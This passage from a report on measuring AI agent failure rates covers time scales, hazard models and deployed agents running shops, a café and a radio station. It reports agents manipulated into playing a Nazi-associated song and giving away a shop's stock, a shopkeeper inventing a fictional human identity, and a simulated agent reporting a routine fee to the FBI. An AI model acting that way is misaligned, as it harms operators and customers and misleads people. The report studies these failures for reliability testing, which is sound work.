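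Orders also have to be of similar difficulty. An agent that fails on 1% of simple orders and 10% of complicated ones fails on 1.9% overall if a tenth of its orders are complicated and 5.5% if half are. To compare two agents that served different customers, the analyst can calculate each agent's failure rate for each kind of order and then apply both sets of rates to the same mix of orders.

A rate per order leaves out risks that build up between orders. If an agent handles three orders a week and its access expires after ten days, the number of orders does not predict well when it will fail. The test with pauses would detect this, because the slow runs would have more failures per order than the fast ones.

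### Comparing models or whole systems

A buyer of a finished product should compare whole systems on the same orders, running each with its own scaffold and its maker's recommended settings. Steps and tokens then matter for cost and speed, but not for deciding which system fails less often.

Somebody who wants to know which model is more reliable has to keep the scaffold, tools, jobs and limits the same. Even then, failures per order are a safer measure than failures per step, because models differ in how many tool calls they put in one reply. The result may also apply only to that scaffold. Suppose two models have these failures per 100 orders:

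| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model N | 2.0 | 1.5 |

M is better than N in scaffold 1 but worse in scaffold 2. The best system is M with scaffold 1, but it would be wrong to call M the more reliable model. A developer who tests a new model only in the scaffold built for its predecessor may have results for only one column of this table.

### What to publish with a failure rate

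Readers can convert a failure rate to the time scale they need only if they know the agent's totals on both scales, such as hours and steps. The slow test above had 30 failures in 2,000 hours and 20,000 steps, which is 15 failures per thousand hours or 1.5 per thousand steps. If the tester had published only one of those rates, readers could not have calculated the other.

A published rate should therefore come with:

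- the definition of failure, and whether its date is that of the fault or the symptom;
- the number of runs, how many failed, and why observation of the others ended;
- the total exposure on every clock, including the censored runs, with definitions of a step, of an order and of which tokens count;
- the conversion rates, such as steps per hour, tokens per step and steps per order, with their spread between runs and any drift during a run;
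- the model, the scaffold and their settings, including reasoning effort and context limit.

Total failures and total exposure are enough only if the hazard is constant. To let readers check that, the tester can report failures and exposure separately for each age band, such as the first 100 steps, the next 400 and the rest. A table with a dozen rows can hold this, but the full event logs are better because they also let readers try time scales the tester did not think of.

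Exposure matters even when nothing failed, because no failures in 3,000 orders is much stronger evidence of reliability than no failures in 30.

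## Real elapsed time and extrapolation to weeks of operation

A tester who runs 1,000 agents in parallel for eight hours collects 8,000 agent-hours, or about eleven months of agent time, but only one working day passes in the outside world. Few passwords expire in a day, few suppliers redesign their websites and few people change jobs, and adding more agents to the test does not make these events happen sooner.

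### What only real time brings

Over weeks of operation, the tools an agent relies on go down, its credentials expire and the websites it uses change. The operator may switch it to a new model. New customers and colleagues make demands that nobody tested the agent on. The agent may also sit idle for days while its notes go out of date. According to Tenten's developer site, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a feature in April 2026 that keeps the context of earlier work and wakes the agent over days or weeks.

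Missing access is a common obstacle even in short sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped of its own accord, the reason in 12% of cases was missing credentials, tokens or access. A user at the keyboard can supply these in a minute, but an agent working alone over a weekend may have to wait until Monday.

Each kind of event adds to the hourly hazard in proportion to how often it happens and how badly the agent copes:

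hazard per hour = events per hour × chance of failure at each event.

Suppose an operator expects the following over four weeks:

| Event | Times in four weeks | Chance of failure each time | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a tool the agent needs | 2 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Expired credential | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Changed website | 3 | 4% | 0.12 |
| New person with an unusual demand | 3 | 2% | 0.06 |

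The last column adds up to 0.34 over 672 hours, or about 0.0005 per hour. The operator can estimate the frequencies from past records. A tester can estimate the chances of failure without waiting weeks, by revoking a credential or shutting down a tool on purpose and seeing what the agent does.

Andon Labs, which operates radio stations hosted by AI agents, has run a test of this kind. A listener once got the Gemini agent to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. In a 2026 talk, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson described copying the station's state and replaying the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, although 25 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. These rates are per request. If listeners made such a request once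 in 100 days, Gemini's hazard from this source would be about 0.005 per day, but how often they ask can only be measured on a real station.

Some events harm an agent only if it is working when they happen. An agent that takes 250 steps an hour will run into a ten-minute outage, but one that takes a step every 20 minutes has an even chance of missing it. An expired credential will still be expired whenever the agent next needs it. Quiet hours therefore reduce the risk from outages but not from expired credentials.

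An agent can also be active while its business is quiet. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shopkeeper agent had another agent as its boss. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". A step clock would count such a night as a lot of work, even though the shop may have had no customers.

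### Speed, queues and parallel agents

An agent also does different amounts of work per hour on different machines. As with processor time, an agent whose risk depends only on steps has twice the hazard per hour on hardware that is twice as fast, although it fails at the same share of jobs. If a busy server makes every request wait in a queue for as long as it takes to process, the hourly hazard halves, but the share of failed jobs again stays the same.

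Pace also varies between tests. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the average run on a benchmark of long computer tasks took 239 episodes and 88.9 minutes. If an episode is roughly a step, that is about 160 steps an hour, compared with 267 actions an hour for the agent that renamed its own account.

When agents run in parallel, agent-hours exceed elapsed hours. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of Codex users among its own staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires an average of more than two and a half agents working around the clock. Sub-agents can also shorten a job's elapsed time by doing several parts of it at once, which Anthropic gives as one reason a turn's duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy.

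Which kind of hour to count depends on the cause of failure. Hours should be added across agents when each agent makes its own mistakes, but elapsed hours should be used when an outage stops every agent at once. Suppose ten agents run for a week, and each faces outages at a rate of 0.0005 per hour. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails is 57%. If all ten agents depend on the same service, the chance is only 8%, but they all fail together. So testing ten agents for one week can't replace testing one agent for ten weeks, at least for failures with a shared cause.

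### A hazard with two parts

The previous section's model has a hazard of *a* per hour plus *b* per step, so the cumulative hazard is *a* × hours + *b* × steps. Suppose *a* = 0.0005 and *b* = 0.00005, so that one hour adds as much risk as ten steps. A tester runs the agent for eight hours at 250 steps an hour, and a customer then deploys it for four weeks at an average of 3 steps an hour, including nights and weekends.

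| | Steps | Hazard from hours | Hazard from steps | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 8 hours at 250 steps an hour | 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 90% |
| Deployment: 4 weeks at 3 steps an hour | 2,016 | 0.336 | 0.101 | 65% |

The two runs contain almost the same number of steps, but elapsed time accounts for 4% of the total hazard in the test and 77% in the deployment.

An analyst with only the test results could attribute all the risk to steps or all of it to hours, and either model would fit the test perfectly. The test's cumulative hazard of 0.104 works out to 0.000052 per step, which predicts a 90% chance of surviving the four weeks, or 0.013 per hour, which predicts a chance of about 0.02%. The step-based prediction is much closer to the true 65%, but it would still lead the customer to expect one deployment in ten to fail instead of one in three.

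The hour clock's prediction is wrong here because it holds only if the agent works at the same pace in deployment as in the test. It would be right for an agent that kept working at 250 steps an hour for four weeks, which would take 168,000 steps and have a 0.02% chance of getting through them.

More than two weights may be necessary. Lee and Whitmore describe a study of railway workers that gave a separate weight to the years spent in each type of job, because some jobs expose people to more diesel exhaust than others. An operator could likewise give separate weights to the hours an agent spends working, waiting for a reply and idle. Estimating each extra weight requires more failures.

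### Measuring the hourly part

A tester can learn very little about *a* from short, busy tests, partly because hours and steps advance together in them. Even if the tester already knew *b* and ran the eight-hour test 1,000 times, about 99 runs would fail with *a* at 0.0005, and about 95 would fail with *a* at zero. Chance alone moves the count by about nine in either direction, so the tester could not tell which value of *a* was correct, even after two million steps.

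Slow runs are much better at showing whether elapsed time adds risk. If the tester leaves 100 agents running for a week at 3 steps an hour, about ten should fail, compared with two or three if steps were the only source of risk. This test takes about 50,000 steps, a fortieth as many as the fast one. However, it takes a real week, and if all 100 agents run in the same week, one bad outage could dominate the result. Starting them in different weeks would reduce this problem.

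### What a forecast assumes

Any forecast from a test assumes that the deployment will have the same mix of tasks and risks. During the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's employees gradually tired of trying to trick the shopkeeper into giving discounts, so a falling failure rate over those months would partly have reflected their boredom. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. A hazard rate measured in Anthropic's office during the quiet months would not have helped predict this.

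The mix includes how many things happen at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes an Andon Labs agent that took purchase requests from about 25 journalists at *Fortune* before a conference. Faced with dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. An agent that handles the same requests one at a time might take as many steps without losing track of any. If the test consisted of short jobs, the forecast also depends on Zhao's prefix assumption, that the start of a long job is no harder than a short one.

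A forecast also has to assume something about the hazard beyond the observed range. Suppose the agent will work nonstop for four weeks at the pace of the test. The following Weibull curves all agree with the 90% survival at eight hours:

| Weibull shape | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 82% | 52% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 73% | 11% | 0.02% |
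| 1.2 | 68% | 1.8% | practically 0 |

After one day, the highest and lowest forecasts are 14 percentage points apart. After four weeks, a shape parameter of 0.6 gives more than a thousand times the survival probability that a constant hazard gives.

The timing of failures within the test gives only a little information about the shape. If 100 runs produce ten failures spread evenly over the eight hours, the best estimate of the shape is about 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.7. At four weeks, that interval corresponds to a chance of survival anywhere from 38% to practically zero. For the slow deployment at 3 steps an hour, a similar uncertainty about the shape *per step* hardly matters, because the deployment has only 16 more steps than the test. The uncertainty there is about how the extra 664 hours affect the risk of failure.

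Even a correct curve for the first eight hours can't account for failures that take longer to develop. A credential that lasts 30 days will not expire in an eight-hour test, however many times the test is repeated, unless the tester starts with an old one. If the agent's credential in the two-part example expires on day 14, and the agent has a 20% chance of failing to renew it, survival over four weeks drops from 65% to 52%.

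Agents running real businesses have had several slow failures. Luna, an agent that runs a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lateness continued until people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. A short test could show whether an agent can write a sensible policy, but not whether it will still apply it months later.

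Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggests that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of the context window. If so, the failure begins after a certain amount of text rather than a certain number of days. If the window held the last 2,500 steps, for example, the eight-hour test would not fill it. Four weeks of operation at 3 steps an hour would not fill it either, but a fifth week would.

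A tester can avoid most of these assumptions by running each test for as long as the deployment will last. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 90% chance of surviving four weeks, the tester needs 29 independent four-week runs without a failure. This works whatever the shape of the hazard, although the mix of tasks still has to match the deployment. The runs are expensive, and by the time they finish the developer may have released a new model.

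### How long deployed agents work alone

Most deployed agents work alone for much less than four weeks. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Four weeks is about 900 times as long as 45 minutes.

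Anthropic counted many turns, but its figures don't give a failure rate because most turns end for reasons other than failure. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Counting every interruption as a failure would make the agent seem less reliable with experienced users, but they let it act without approval more often and step in when they see a need. Treating interrupted turns as ordinary censored runs would also be wrong, because they were probably more likely than other turns to be heading for failure. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

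*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a Microsoft study of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. In one week of June 2026, the study recorded 13.5 million sessions, 774.7 million tool calls and 760.5 million model calls, or about 56 model calls per session. With that many calls, a count of failed sessions would give a very precise estimate of the average failure rate per call. But that rate would apply to sessions of a few dozen calls, and extrapolating it to weeks of operation would require all the assumptions above.

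Single long runs have the opposite problem. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026), an agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool, using about 13 million tokens and writing about 30,000 lines of code. If failure means breaking down before the end, this is one censored run with no failures in 25 hours. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with any constant hazard up to about 0.12 per hour, a rate at which an agent would have a 6% chance of lasting one day. People are also more likely to write about a run that worked.

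### Shops and a café run by agents

The longest deployments with published accounts are businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase of the office shop, and the *Nextgov/FCW* columnist who visited the café in June 2026 wrote about the subject again in November. None of the accounts gives the number of steps or tool calls.

| Business | Time covered | What people did | What can be counted |
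|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month in spring 2025 | Restocked the fridge, acted as wholesaler, pointed out mistakes | One run, no count of actions |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months, to December 2025 | Stocked shelves, checked purchases, rescued the agents from bad deals, changed the model and tools | One business with four machines, no count of actions |
| Café in Stockholm | Mid-March to November 2026 | Made the coffee, fixed technical problems, replaced the model | One café under two models, no count of actions |
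| Andon Market | Several months of 2026 | Served customers, reviewed and carried out a dismissal | One shop, "dozens of decisions daily" |

The figure of dozens of decisions a day at Andon Market comes from Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna itself. According to the post, Luna makes most of these decisions without human input and turns to its board when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. The figure is too vague to use as a denominator. It would be close to the 72 steps a day in the two-part example if each decision took one step, but most probably take several.

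Without step counts, an analyst can calculate a rate only per day or per month, and only for a failure with a clear date. One such failure occurred in the first phase of Project Vend. On 31 March 2025 the shopkeeper invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after telling itself that the episode was an April Fool's joke, but Anthropic doesn't know what caused the confusion or the recovery. One episode in about a month gives a rate of one per month, with a 95% interval from one in about 40 months to more than five a month. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because nobody defined this kind of failure until it had happened.

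The agent also failed in many smaller ways that month. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes below cost, and it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. If any of these counts as a failure, the run failed early, and the remaining weeks add no data for estimating the hazard rate of first failures.

In phase two, the business did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model twice since phase one, added tools, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The months of operation therefore cover several different agents, each running for a short time, so a falling failure rate across them would be little evidence of how any one agent's failure rate changes the longer it runs.

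The café raises the same difficulty. Google's Gemini ran it first, and by June GPT-5.5 had taken over. Petersson thought GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better, but pointed out that Gemini had managed the café while newspapers were writing about it, which brought unusual demand. The model and the calendar period changed together, and data from one café cannot separate their effects.

Reports on the café's early weeks also differ depending on what they measure. On 12 May, Landymore reported that the café had taken $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and used over $16,000 of its budget. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), based on the first two weeks. By the time Nextgov/FCW published *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the café had lost 93.8% of its starting money in under three months. In November, Tuutti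 (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the agent's token costs matched or exceeded its revenue.

Specific mistakes would define agent failure better here than losing money, since a competent human manager might also lose money in a café with so few customers. For example, Mona arranged a 5 a.m. delivery for which the driver had neither a key nor a door code, and it booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. An operator could count such mistakes per delivery and per booking, and the café's records should show how many deliveries and bookings there were.

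### Simulated and real shops

The vending machine is the closest match between simulation and reality. A run of the original Vending-Bench had 2,000 messages in 5 to 10 hours, or 200 to 400 an hour, which is close to the eight-hour test in the two-part example. The office shop spread its work over a month of real time, so any failure caused by elapsed time had far longer to appear there.

The two settings also expose the agent to different people. The original simulation calculates sales with a formula, so no customer argues about a price. In the office, customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods, which was one of its main weaknesses. The simulation would have given a hazard of zero for that failure however many simulated years it covered. It did produce breakdowns that resemble the blue-blazer episode, such as the run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a routine fee to the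 FBI. Such breakdowns may last longer in a simulation where nobody intervenes than in the office, where people questioned the agent's claims and it was back to normal the next day.

Success in one real business doesn't carry over to another either. By June 2026, Petersson told *Fortune* that the office vending machine had been doing so well after six months that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the machine as still running autonomously. Meanwhile, the café and the shop were losing money. Petersson says this is because they are messier, with contractors, staff and city regulators to deal with. A vending simulation is therefore a poor basis for predicting how an agent will run a café, even if its hazard per step is accurate for vending machines.

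Andon Labs' copies of real businesses are a compromise. The agent starts with its real history, and everything after the copy is simulated. Petersson says that agents are much less likely to recognise such a simulation, especially in the first few turns. Testers can use this method to see how an agent with months of notes and half-forgotten policies responds to a particular event, and they can repeat the test as often as they like, but the real business has to run for those months first.
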